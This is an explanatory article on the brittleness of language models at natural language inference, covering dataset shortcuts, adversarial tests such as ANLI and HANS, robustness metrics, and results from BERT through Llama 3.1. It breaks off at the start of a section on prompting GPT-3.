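# Did larger and instruction-tuned language models become less brittle?

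## What is the brittleness gap, and how is it measured?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text by predicting missing or following words. Researchers judge such programs mainly by accuracy, the share of test questions answered correctly. Between 2018 and 2020, BERT, which Google released in 2018, and its successors came close to human accuracy on several widely used tests. They did much worse on altered versions of the same tasks, sometimes when only a few words had been swapped. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, noted that the best models scored below random guessing on some of these versions.

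Researchers call a model brittle when it does well on a standard test but worse on a version built to defeat shortcuts or vary the input. The brittleness gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions.

### Standard tests and the shortcuts in them

Researchers usually make a standard test by collecting one large batch of questions with answers, training the model on most of it and holding back the rest for testing. The test questions are new to the model, but they come from the same source as the training questions, were written under the same instructions and contain the same kind of text.

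Natural language inference (NLI) is the task on which researchers have studied the consequences most closely. The model reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. It decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (anyone who accepts the first must accept the second), contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the label is "neutral". Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built a collection for this task about a hundred times larger than earlier ones, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). They showed some 2,500 online workers the captions of photographs, without the photographs, and asked for three new captions each time: one certainly true, one possibly true and one certainly false. The instructions included a worked example for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

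- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors."
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

SNLI holds 570,152 such pairs. Bowman and colleagues set aside 10,000 for testing and another 10,000 for tuning models during development, and made sure no photo caption was used in more than one part. But the workers' habits appear in every part.

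Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured how much those habits reveal about the correct label. They trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises it could not do the task as intended, yet it labelled 67% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI (MNLI), a later collection that covers more kinds of text, it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

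The workers' wording hinted at the label. When they needed a false sentence, they tended to use "nobody", "no" and "never". When they needed a true one, they made the premise vaguer, changing a dog to an animal or a beach to "outdoors". For a neutral one, they often added a purpose or a cause. Even the word "cat" was associated with contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Gururangan and colleagues suspected that the worked example had primed the workers, since it contains "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick".

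Training rewards a right answer however the model reaches it, and a model can often reach it with a simple rule, such as labeling an example a contradiction because it contains "nobody". *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines shortcut learning as the use of simple decision rules that do not hold up outside the familiar cases. A standard test cannot expose such a rule, because the rule also works on the test questions.

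Gururangan and colleagues tested how much full NLI models, which see the premise, depend on these clues. They split the test set into easy pairs, which their premise-blind classifier had got right, and hard pairs, which it had got wrong. The strongest of three NLI models scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. Shortcuts may not explain all of that difference, because pairs without verbal clues may be difficult for other reasons. The easy pairs are valid examples, since a model has to learn somewhere that a dog is an animal, but the dataset has too few pairs in which the clue points to the wrong answer. SNLI still contains these clues. The hypothesis-only classifier in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) relies on "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as its main signs of contradiction.

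### Four kinds of harder test

Researchers have built tests against this weakness in four main ways.

To collect questions adversarially, people write them against a particular model and keep those it gets wrong. The best-known example is *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI; Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), in which online workers tried to fool strong models and other workers checked the labels. One premise defines a melee weapon as one used in hand-to-hand combat, unlike a ranged weapon. A worker wrote the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which contradicts the premise, but the model answered "entailment".

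A challenge set tests for one known weakness instead of sampling the whole task. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a challenge set generated from sentence templates. It tests whether a model relies on the shortcut that shared words mean entailment. For example, it pairs the premise "The doctors visited the lawyer" with the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctors", which uses the same words but does not follow from the premise.

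A contrast set is a group of test items that differ by small edits, which usually change the correct answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, made such sets for ten existing tests. In one item, the model has to decide whether the remark that school uniforms emphasize social divisions is an argument for or against a claim. The correct answer is "against" when the claim is that pupils should wear uniforms at school, but changes to "for" when the claim is that schools should ban them.

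A perturbation suite applies changes that should not affect the correct answer, such as typos, synonyms or irrelevant additions. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced AdvGLUE, which applies 14 methods of these and related kinds to GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks. One method turns "foolish" into "fo01ish", a change that human readers hardly notice. ELECTRA, one of the strong models of the time, averaged 93.16 on GLUE and 41.69 on AdvGLUE.

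Contrast sets and perturbation suites both use small edits, but they detect opposite faults. A model that ignores the edits passes the perturbation test and fails the contrast set, while a model that changes its answer after every edit may do the reverse. Gardner and colleagues therefore insisted that their sets were not adversarial examples. They also kept models out of the writing process, because questions collected against one model reflect that model's particular weaknesses. In practice the categories overlap. For example, AdvGLUE includes some ANLI questions.

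On all four kinds of test, failure is stronger evidence than success. Gardner and colleagues point out that a model's errors show it has not learned the task as intended, whereas a good score shows only that it handled the variations someone thought to write down.

### Four measures, and a way to misread them

If a hypothetical model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in their original form and 60 after someone alters them, its brittleness gap is 90 − 60 = 30 percentage points.

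The relative drop expresses the same loss as a share of the original score, 1 − 60/90, or 33%. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls it the "performance drop rate" and uses it to compare tasks with different scoring scales. As *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) points out, a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 counts as a drop of 87.5%, but a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 counts as a drop of minus 700%, so a few improvements can dominate an average. If the original score is zero and the new one is not, the measure is undefined.

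The attack success rate follows individual questions. Of the questions that the model answered correctly before the change, it is the share that the model gets wrong afterwards:

attack success rate = (right before and wrong after) ÷ (right before)

If the invented model's 60 correct answers were all among its original 90, then 30 answers became wrong and the attack success rate is 30/90, or 33%, the same as the relative drop. But a change can also turn wrong answers into right ones, sometimes by luck. Suppose the model now correctly answers 5 of the 10 questions it first got wrong. To end at 60, it must have lost 35 of its original 90, so the attack success rate is 39%, although the gap is still 30 points. The rate therefore counts losses that the gap hides when chance gains offset them. Wang and colleagues used it to compare their attack methods, and *StabilityBench* (2026) uses the same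 fraction, renamed "Bait Degradation Rate", to test recent models on questions that follow a misleading exchange in a chat.

Consistency, a metric used with contrast sets, is the share of sets in which the model gets every item right. It is lower than ordinary accuracy because a single mistake makes the whole set count as wrong.

The gap is the easiest of these numbers to misread, because it can shrink even when a model gets worse. Suppose that two newer models follow the invented one. The first scores 92% on the original questions and 80% on the altered ones, and the second scores 70% and 58%. Both cut the gap from 30 points to 12. The first did so by improving on the altered questions. The second did worse than the old model on both sets, but its score fell further on the original questions.

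This happens with real models too. Tu and colleagues trained several on MNLI and tested them on MNLI-style questions and on HANS. One was a BERT network that had not first been trained on general text, so it learned only from the MNLI examples. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but was trained on about ten times as much general text. The gaps and drops below are calculated from the accuracies Tu and colleagues report.

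| Model | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no general pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 18.0 | 27% |
| BERT-base, pretrained | 84.5% | 62.5% | 22.0 | 26% |
| RoBERTa-large, pretrained | 89.1% | 77.1% | 12.0 | 13% |

Judged by the gap alone, the network without pretraining seems less brittle than BERT-base, though it is less accurate on both tests. Half of the HANS questions have "entailment" as their correct answer, so a model that always relies on shared words scores 50%, and this network scores almost exactly that. Its gap is small because its MNLI accuracy was lower to begin with. RoBERTa-large has a smaller gap because it does better on HANS, scoring more than 14 points above BERT-base. The gap also doesn't account for the different scores a model would get by guessing, since MNLI has three labels and HANS has two. A gap therefore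 means little without the two accuracies used to calculate it. *DecodingTrust* (2023), an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reports both accuracies on AdvGLUE, along with the drop and the attack success rate.

### How models changed after 2020

Researchers trained all the models in the table in two stages. They first pretrained each network on general text, then fine-tuned it on hundreds of thousands of examples of one task, such as the 393,000 pairs in MNLI. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. BERT had 110 million weights in its base version and 340 million in its large one.

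In 2020 OpenAI tried to skip the second stage. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, about 500 times as many as BERT-large. It was a base model, meaning its developers had trained it only to predict text. To get an answer, they wrote a prompt containing an instruction, then usually 10 to 100 solved examples, then the new question, and they did not change the weights. They called this few-shot use, or zero-shot if the prompt had no examples.

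Developers soon returned to training models further after pretraining, this time for more than a single task. Instruction tuning fine-tunes a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that it does what a user asks without needing several examples. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains it to give answers that people rate highly. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in late 2022, made such models familiar to the public. Reasoning models, which appeared from 2024, write out a long chain of thought, the intermediate steps of an argument or calculation, before they answer.

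Brown and colleagues gave a reason to expect that prompting would reduce brittleness. They argued that a model is more likely to exploit accidental patterns when it has more capacity and narrower training data, and fine-tuning a large network on one dataset combines the two. The link between "nobody" and contradiction is peculiar to SNLI and similar datasets, and fine-tuning on SNLI builds it into the weights because using it lowers the training error. A prompted model has not been trained this way, so it has to rely on what it learned about language in general. Work on smaller models was consistent with this argument. According to *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022), early studies that used prompts but still adjusted the weights to the task found that robustness suffered just as it did under ordinary fine-tuning.

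Brown and colleagues added that zero-shot use avoids accidental patterns unless these occur very widely in the pretraining text, and some of them may. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses correctly labeled 72% of SNLI and 88% of a comparable set written by GPT-4. So GPT-4 produces the old verbal clues at least as reliably as the online workers did, but it does not necessarily use them when it answers test items.

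Solved examples in a prompt can also teach a model a shortcut, without any change to its weights. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) showed that models picked up a misleading pattern that appeared in just one of the examples, and that larger models did so more often. Instruction tuning again adjusts the weights to task data, though the data is far more varied, and some of the collections developers use include the public NLI sets.

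Prompting also added a new source of errors, because a prompted model needs a written request and a fine-tuned BERT does not. Zhu and colleagues observed that the same prompt is often used for many questions, so a typo in the prompt may spoil many answers, whereas a typo in a question would spoil only one.

The argument for prompting therefore applies most directly to brittleness that comes from the quirks of a narrow training set. It applies less to brittleness caused by misspelt words, changed details in a familiar problem or the phrasing of the request. Larger models might have improved on those for other reasons, or not at all. Which kinds of brittleness shrank between GPT-3 and the reasoning models of 2026?

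## How well do larger models do on Adversarial NLI?

ANLI consists of questions that strong models of 2019 answered wrongly, so a newer model's score is a fairly direct measure of whether those mistakes persist. GPT-3 scored little better than guessing in 2020. By 2024 the larger base models did far better than a fine-tuned BERT, but a team mostly from Meta tested six, and none passed 70% on the hardest round.

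### How online workers built the test

Nie and colleagues gave each online worker a passage and a target label, and asked for a hypothesis that fitted the label but that a model would get wrong. The worker immediately saw the probability the model assigned to each label. If the model was wrong, the worker noted why it might have failed. If the model was right, the worker tried again with the same passage and label, up to five times in round 1 and up to ten in the later rounds.

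One passage in round 1 describes a Mexican newspaper editor and mentions "his assassination". Asked for a statement that followed from the passage, the worker wrote "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia". The model answered "neutral". The worker guessed that the model did not recognise the phrase "laid waste".

Two other workers then checked each hypothesis that had fooled the model, and a third broke ties. If two checkers agreed with the writer's label, the pair counted as a confirmed error and the writer earned a bonus. If two agreed on a different label, the pair went into the training data only. If no two agreed, Nie and colleagues discarded it. The checkers' labels matched the writer's 86% of the time in round 1 and 84% in round 3, about the same rate as for SNLI.

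The development and test sets contain only examples that the model was confirmed to have gotten wrong. The three labels are nearly equally common, so random guessing scores about 33%. The training data also include the many examples that the model answered correctly, which nobody checked.

The data from each round helped train the model that workers faced in the next. In round 1 the workers faced BERT-Large, which Nie and colleagues had fine-tuned on SNLI and MNLI. For round 2 they switched to RoBERTa and added to the training data the round 1 examples and FEVER, a collection of factual claims paired with evidence. They trained several copies and picked one at random for every attempt, so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single network. For round 3 they added the round 2 data and drew passages from news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to guides as well as Wikipedia.

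| Round | Model to fool | Training pairs | Test pairs | Attempts that were confirmed errors | That model's test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-Large | 16,946 | 1,000 | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| 2 | RoBERTa, several copies | 45,460 | 1,000 | 8.1% | 19.3% |
| 3 | RoBERTa, several copies | 100,459 | 1,200 | 8.6% | 20.4% |

The models became harder to fool after the first round. Workers needed an average of 3.4 attempts per passage in round 1 and 6.4 in each of rounds 2 and 3. The share of confirmed errors fell to 6.9% on the round 3 passages that came from Wikipedia. Checking also mattered more in rounds 2 and 3, when the checkers confirmed only about half of the model's apparent errors.

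### What the scores of the fooled models mean

BERT-Large scored zero on round 1 because the test set contained only questions it had answered wrong. The RoBERTa models could score above zero, since one copy might correctly answer a question that another got wrong, but they still did worse than guessing. Nie and colleagues concluded that the workers had found weaknesses common to that type of model. The RoBERTa models used in round 3 scored 91.0% on MNLI and 20.4% on the questions written against them, a brittleness gap of more than 70 points.

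Much of that gap comes from how the questions were selected, because any model would score badly on a collection of its own confirmed errors. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned only on SNLI and MNLI, the same data BERT-Large was trained on, scored 47.6% on round 1. Changing the model was therefore enough to fix almost half of BERT's mistakes without adversarial training. The same RoBERTa model scored only 25.4% and 22.1% on the rounds aimed at RoBERTa.

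For GPT-3 and later models, ANLI is therefore a fixed set of hard questions and no longer an adversarial test in the strict sense. A high score shows that a model can answer questions that fooled earlier models, but not how quickly a worker with ten attempts could find new ones that fool it. This is why Nie and colleagues proposed collecting further rounds if models ever mastered the existing ones.

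Fine-tuning on ANLI's own training data helped more than fine-tuning on ordinary data. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of RoBERTa's SNLI and MNLI training pairs with the same number of ANLI pairs, its accuracy on the round 3 development set rose from 27.1% to 42.0%. The benefit on other hard tests was uneven. Adding ANLI to the training data raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 62.1% to 80.6% on numerical reasoning questions, but only from 61.9% to 62.2% on questions with distracting negations. On questions with misleading word overlap, accuracy fell slightly, from 67.9% to 67.4%.

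Even after this training, the best results were modest. RoBERTa scored 73.8% on round 1, and XLNet, another strong model of 2019, scored 50.7% on round 2 and 48.3% on round 3. XLNet was weaker than RoBERTa on MNLI, so it probably did better on the later rounds because the workers had not been trying to fool it.

Those best scores look weaker still beside those of a RoBERTa model trained on the same collections but shown only the hypotheses. It scored 49.7% on round 1, 46.3% on round 2 and 42.8% on round 3. The full model, which also saw the passages, scored 48.9% on round 2 and 44.4% on round 3, less than three points higher each time. Nie and colleagues took this as evidence of how hard the questions were, and showed that the training data was sound by using it alone to reach 86% on MNLI. But the hypothesis-only scores also mean that a model could get into the forties on round 3 by learning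 how the workers tended to phrase each label, without relating the hypothesis to the passage.

### GPT-3 in 2020

OpenAI tested GPT-3 on all three rounds. The prompt gave the passage, then the hypothesis as a question followed by "True, False, or Neither?", and the model had to answer with one of those words. In one round 3 item, a speaker complains that a tax loophole was shut and then expanded again. The hypothesis is "The loophole is now gone", and the right answer is "False".

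OpenAI built GPT-3 in eight sizes. The seven smaller models, with up to 13 billion weights, scored between 30.6% and 36.0% on every round, about what guessing would produce, whether the prompt contained no solved examples, one or fifty. Only the model with 175 billion weights did noticeably better, and only in one setting.

The table sets these results beside those of the fine-tuned models from Nie and colleagues, whose training covered SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and ANLI itself.

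| Model | Tuned on inference questions? | Request | Solved examples in prompt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | Yes | Text pair only | None | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| RoBERTa | Yes | Text pair only | None | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| XLNet | Yes | Text pair only | None | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion weights | No | True, False, or Neither | 50 | 33.3% | 32.6% | 34.5% |
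| GPT-3, 175 billion weights | No | True, False, or Neither | None | 34.6% | 35.4% | 34.5% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights | No | True, False, or Neither | 1 | 32.0% | 33.9% | 35.1% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights | No | True, False, or Neither | 50 | 36.8% | 34.0% | 40.2% |

OpenAI pointed out that with fifty examples the largest model closed almost half the gap between chance and the best score on round 3 ((40.2 − 33.3) ÷ (48.3 − 33.3), or 46%). The same calculation gives 9% for round 1 and 4% for round 2. A model that guesses on 1,000 three-way questions will typically score within about 1.5 points of 33.3%, so the round 2 result is indistinguishable from guessing and the round 1 result is only slightly better. The round 3 result is too far above chance to be luck, since OpenAI estimated the random error there at about 1.2 points.

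This is still a small achievement, because the best score on round 3 was low and GPT-3's 40.2% is below the 42.8% that RoBERTa reached without seeing the passages. That comparison is a little unfair to GPT-3, which had only fifty examples from which to learn the workers' habits, while RoBERTa had some 160,000 training pairs.

GPT-3 also did poorly on tests that were not adversarial. On RTE, an older inference test with two possible answers, it scored 69.0%, compared with 71.7% for a fine-tuned BERT-Large and 92.5% for the best tuned model. On a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than chance, and rewording the prompt did not fix this. OpenAI suspected that GPT-3 was generally weak at comparing two pieces of text. If so, its ANLI scores reflect poor inference in general as well as any particular weakness on adversarial questions, and it would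 be misleading to call the model brittle on this evidence.

Some researchers took the result to mean that making models larger would not be enough. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) suggested that progress on ANLI might need "radically new ideas".

### Llama and Mistral in 2024

Four years later, ordinary base models had made much of that progress without any such change of approach. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) noted that developers of large language models seldom used NLI tests any more, and asked whether the tests had become too easy, too hard or uninformative. They ran five NLI tests on six base models: Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, and Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Mixtral 8x22B from the company Mistral. For ANLI they used the 1,200 development questions of round 3.

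The prompt gave the premise and the hypothesis, then listed "A. Entailment", "B. Neutral" and "C. Contradiction" and ended with "Answer:". Madaan and colleagues compared the probabilities the model assigned to the three letters and took the most probable one as its answer. They drew the solved examples at random once, kept them fixed, and did little prompt tuning.

With no solved examples, all six models did rather poorly on ANLI. A single example improved the results sharply. Additional examples helped little after the first three or four, and accuracy levelled off at around ten examples. The jump from zero to one probably reflects the format more than inference ability, because a base model without an example has little indication that it should answer with a single letter. By contrast, GPT-3 gained nothing from one example on ANLI and needed fifty to show any improvement.

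When given examples, the larger models of both families far outperformed a fine-tuned BERT. Accuracy on ANLI also rose with size within each family. The Llama results are the best evidence that size itself helped, because Meta trained all three versions, up to 405 billion weights, on the same amount of text. Still, no model exceeded 70% on round 3.

On some of the other tests in the same experiment, the best models reached 80 to 90%. Their ANLI scores were therefore at least 10 points lower than their scores on those easier tests, and at least 20 points lower where the easier score was near 90%. XLNet, the best tuned model of 2019 on round 3, scored 89.6% on MNLI and 48.3% on ANLI, a gap of 41 points. The setups differ too much for an exact comparison, since XLNet's weights had been adjusted to the task and Nie and colleagues scored it on the test questions instead of the development questions.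 But the gap has narrowed a lot, because accuracy rose on the hard questions without falling on the easy ones.

Madaan and colleagues also studied when this ability appears during training. They trained two models from scratch on the Llama 3 design, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and tested them at intervals with four solved examples in the prompt. Each model read 2 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). The larger one began to improve on ANLI after about 250 billion tokens and overtook the fine-tuned BERT after about 500 billion. The smaller one improved slowly, and on three of the other tests, SNLI, MNLI and HANS, it never got above chance.

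The finished Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights does better than that, so Madaan and colleagues inferred that small models acquire the skill late in training. They could not train one long enough to observe this. Performance therefore seems to depend on both model size and the amount of training text. The 70-billion-weight model had only begun to improve at one point in training, but it outperformed BERT after training on twice as much text.

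The improvement was not perfectly smooth. Madaan and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that takes every pair of test points during training and subtracts the share in which the later score is lower from the share in which it is higher. Tau is 1 for steady improvement and 0 for no trend. For the 70-billion-weight model, tau on ANLI was 0.67, so the later of two test points had the higher accuracy roughly five times out of six. An ANLI score taken at one moment of training can therefore be slightly misleading, though the trend is clear.

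In the same experiment, contamination did not appear to explain the gains, although almost every ANLI item shares some text with the training data because the passages came from public sources.

Madaan and colleagues found the 70% ceiling in base models from 2023 and 2024, which had to answer with a letter immediately, without a chain of thought. They left instruction-tuned models for later work. A reasoning model from 2025 or 2026 can compare the hypothesis with the passage clause by clause before it answers, and it may well score higher. The experiment cannot show by how much, and it would be a mistake to quote its ceiling as the limit of current systems.

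### Which questions were hard, and whether that has changed

Williams and colleagues studied what kinds of reasoning ANLI requires. A linguist with a decade of experience spent several hundred hours marking all 3,200 development questions with the types of inference a person would need to reach the right label. A question could have several types. A second linguist repeated the work on 200 questions, and for the broad categories the two agreed 92% of the time on whether a given type applied.

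The questions fall into five broad categories, plus one for flawed items. Numerical questions depend on dates, ages or counting. One passage describes a 2004 horror film that remade a 1978 film of the same name, and the hypothesis, written in 2019, is that the film "is both 41 years old and 15 years old". Basic questions involve ordinary logic and word meaning, such as negation, comparison and idioms. Reference questions require the reader to track who or what a name or pronoun stands for. Tricky questions rely on wordplay, rearranged syntax or what a speaker implies. In one passage, Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis that he gave "some" of it counts as a contradiction. Reasoning questions need knowledge from outside the passage, such as the fact that a lamppost hit by a motorcyclist was not moving at the time.

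The table gives the share of questions in each round that involve each type. The last column is the average probability, across all three rounds, that the RoBERTa model from round 3 assigned to the correct label.

| Type | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | RoBERTa's probability for the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% | 0.52 |
| Basic | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% | 0.44 |
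| Reference | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% | 0.41 |
| Tricky | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% | 0.45 |
| Reasoning | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% | 0.45 |

Williams and colleagues concluded that reference questions were the hardest overall for the models of the time, followed by tricky and reasoning questions. Among reasoning questions, the round 3 RoBERTa did best when the hypothesis described something likely, and fairly well on simple containment, such as New York City being on the East Coast. It did worse on facts missing from the passage and worst on debatable opinions.

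This ranking is not very firm, because the differences between types are small and the order varies from model to model. For example, the BERT-Large of round 1 gave the correct label a lower probability on tricky questions (0.21) than on reference questions (0.26). The round in which a question was written mattered much more than its type. Questions were hard for these models mostly because people had selected the ones the models got wrong. The round 3 RoBERTa gave the correct label an average probability of 0.65 to 0.73 on every type in round 1, and 0.20 to 0.25 on every type in round 3, where the workers had been writing against it. Numerical questions were its worst type in round 3, although they were its best overall.

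The steep fall in numerical questions between rounds 2 and 3 also calls for caution, because it came when the passages stopped being mainly from Wikipedia, whose articles tend to open with dates. Across the whole collection, 39.7% of the Wikipedia questions involved numbers, compared with 17.2% of the news questions and 3.5% of the fiction. The fall may therefore not mean that RoBERTa had learned to handle numbers and that workers had given up on them. Williams and colleagues thought this had happened to some extent between rounds 1 and 2, but the drop there was small.

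The change in the mix of question types may partly explain why GPT-3, which was generally poor at inference, got its only clear result on round 3. There is even less evidence about the larger models of 2024, because Madaan and colleagues reported only one accuracy figure per model for all of round 3. The best models they tested must have learned to answer many questions of the common types, since almost two thirds of that round involves reasoning beyond the passage. It is unknown whether references and trick wording account for more than their share of the remaining errors.

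## Do larger models still rely on word overlap?

ANLI mixes many kinds of difficulty, so its scores do not show which sentence patterns a model still gets wrong. HANS scores do, because McCoy and colleagues generated every item from a known template. These scores suggest that larger models have largely stopped relying on one shortcut but still follow two others part of the time. They recognize when two people in a sentence have swapped roles, which BERT almost never did. But the 2023 version of GPT-4 still accepted about half of the hypotheses that repeated part of the premise word for word without following from it.

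### The shortcuts and the templates

HANS targets three shortcuts, each an assumption about what a premise entails:

- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. By this rule, "The senators mentioned the artist" entails "The artist mentioned the senators".
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. By this rule, "The senator near the lawyer danced" entails "The lawyer danced".
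- Constituent: a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause. By this rule, "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" entails "The actor slept".

A hypothesis that copies a complete grammatical unit from the premise, such as a clause, also copies a run of words, and any hypothesis that copies a run of words has lexical overlap with the premise. To separate these shortcuts, McCoy and colleagues made sure that no lexical overlap item copies a run of words and that no subsequence item copies a complete grammatical unit.

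For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. A program then generated 1,000 examples from each of the 30 templates. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either direction, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis just because it is absurd. For example, a judge can advise an actor as easily as an actor can advise a judge. They also merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into a single label, "non-entailment", because people could reasonably disagree about which of the two fits. If the judge helped the actor, for instance, the actor may or may not have helped the judge.

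McCoy et al. (2019) expected models to learn the lexical overlap rule, which assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. MNLI's training set has 2,158 examples that support this rule and only 261 that contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get these right by learning a separate rule about negation while still relying on word overlap.

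BERT behaved like a model that relies on word overlap. After fine-tuning on MNLI, it scored 84% on MNLI and at least 95% on the HANS entailment items for each shortcut. On the non-entailment items, where guessing would have given 50%, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequence and 16% for constituent. It scored 10% or less on 10 of the 15 non-entailment templates, and zero when the subject and object were swapped. Its best score on a non-entailment template was 50%, for clauses introduced by words such as "unless". For example, "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" does not entail "The senators ran". It does not entail "The professors recommended the doctor" either, but BERT never rejected main clauses like this one.

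BERT probably knew the grammar it needed. Earlier work had found it good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT had not learned from MNLI how to use that knowledge for inference. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, about 8% of MNLI's size, BERT's accuracy on every part of HANS rose to nearly 100%.

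The training was repeated with some templates left out, to test whether BERT had merely memorised them. On sentences like "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor", BERT now rejected "The senator saw the actor" 93% of the time, up from 1%, although it had not trained on that template. But on passive sentences whose hypothesis does follow, its accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. The added data still contained passives that did not entail their hypothesis, so BERT had probably learned to reject the hypothesis whenever the sentence was passive.

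People find HANS harder than MNLI, but they do not share BERT's bias. Online workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists scored 97% on HANS. The workers did about equally well on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%). McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of the 200 workers for failing simple control questions, so the workers' HANS scores come only from the 95 who passed.

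### A model with 530 billion weights

In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) tested a base model from Microsoft and NVIDIA with 530 billion weights, about three times as many as GPT-3. They put solved HANS examples in the prompt and had the model answer "True" or "False". GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, stayed around chance regardless of the number of examples. The larger model reached 70.2% with two examples, and its accuracy had risen over the course of pretraining.

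The two examples helped partly by making the format clear. Without them, the model gave "True" and "False" only 70% of the total probability on average, and with them it gave the two words practically all of it. The examples also reduced the model's strong built-in preference for one of the labels. For most versions of the model that Smith and colleagues saved during training, accuracy was highest with two examples and fell with more.

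That last result depended on how Smith and colleagues chose the solved examples, which always came from templates other than the test item's. Otherwise, a model might see a sentence with the same pattern and its answer, and only have to copy the answer. When they dropped this rule, accuracy rose as they added examples, because the prompt was increasingly likely to contain the test item's template.

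The model therefore learned from the examples how to treat particular sentence patterns, and this did not generalize well to other patterns. This weakens the argument by Brown and colleagues that prompting avoids the problem of narrow training data, because the examples in a prompt are also a narrow sample. Smith and colleagues found that a model can overfit to them in much the same way. The version of Megatron-Turing with the most pretraining, 270 billion tokens, benefited from extra examples of other patterns, so more scale and more text may reduce the problem.

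The mix of labels in the prompt also affected accuracy, which rose from 70.2% to 73% with two examples of the same label. By Smith and colleagues' definitions, that label was entailment, and showing only entailment makes a model more likely to answer "entailment". If so, the model must have been rejecting too many valid hypotheses before, which is the opposite of the fault HANS was built to detect. Yet Smith and colleagues write that the model's built-in biases at first made it very susceptible to the three shortcuts. The label it favoured probably varied with the prompt.

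They raised the score to 78.6% by using more examples and shifting the decision threshold. Normally the more probable of the two words counts as the answer. If a model favours one word regardless of the question, shifting the threshold corrects for this. The 78.6% measures how well the model's probabilities separate valid from invalid hypotheses after correcting for this bias. A user who supplied two examples and took the more probable word as the answer could expect about 70%.

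Smith and colleagues gave the model 32 examples, applied a similar correction, and scored each template separately. The model handled swapped subjects and objects correctly 97.5% of the time and misleading passives 94.7%, while BERT had scored zero on both. It did worst, at 26.2%, on sentences such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned", which does not imply that the managers heard the secretary. People can also misread sentences whose opening words suggest the wrong structure. In a psycholinguistic experiment that McCoy and colleagues cite, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" answered that Jerry had played the violin, which the sentence does not say.

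Other errors look less like human mistakes. "The secretaries encouraged the scientists and the actors" implies that the secretaries encouraged the actors, but the model accepted hypotheses like this only 45.6% of the time. This surprised Smith and colleagues, who took it as a warning that human intuition about what is easy for a language model may be limited.

### Why GPT-3 beat RoBERTa on one test and not on another

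Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable*, compared a prompted model with fine-tuned ones on two tests of word overlap. Their "GPT-3" was mainly code-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model trained on both code and ordinary text. For HANS, they gave it 16 random examples from MNLI, the dataset used to fine-tune the BERT and RoBERTa models.

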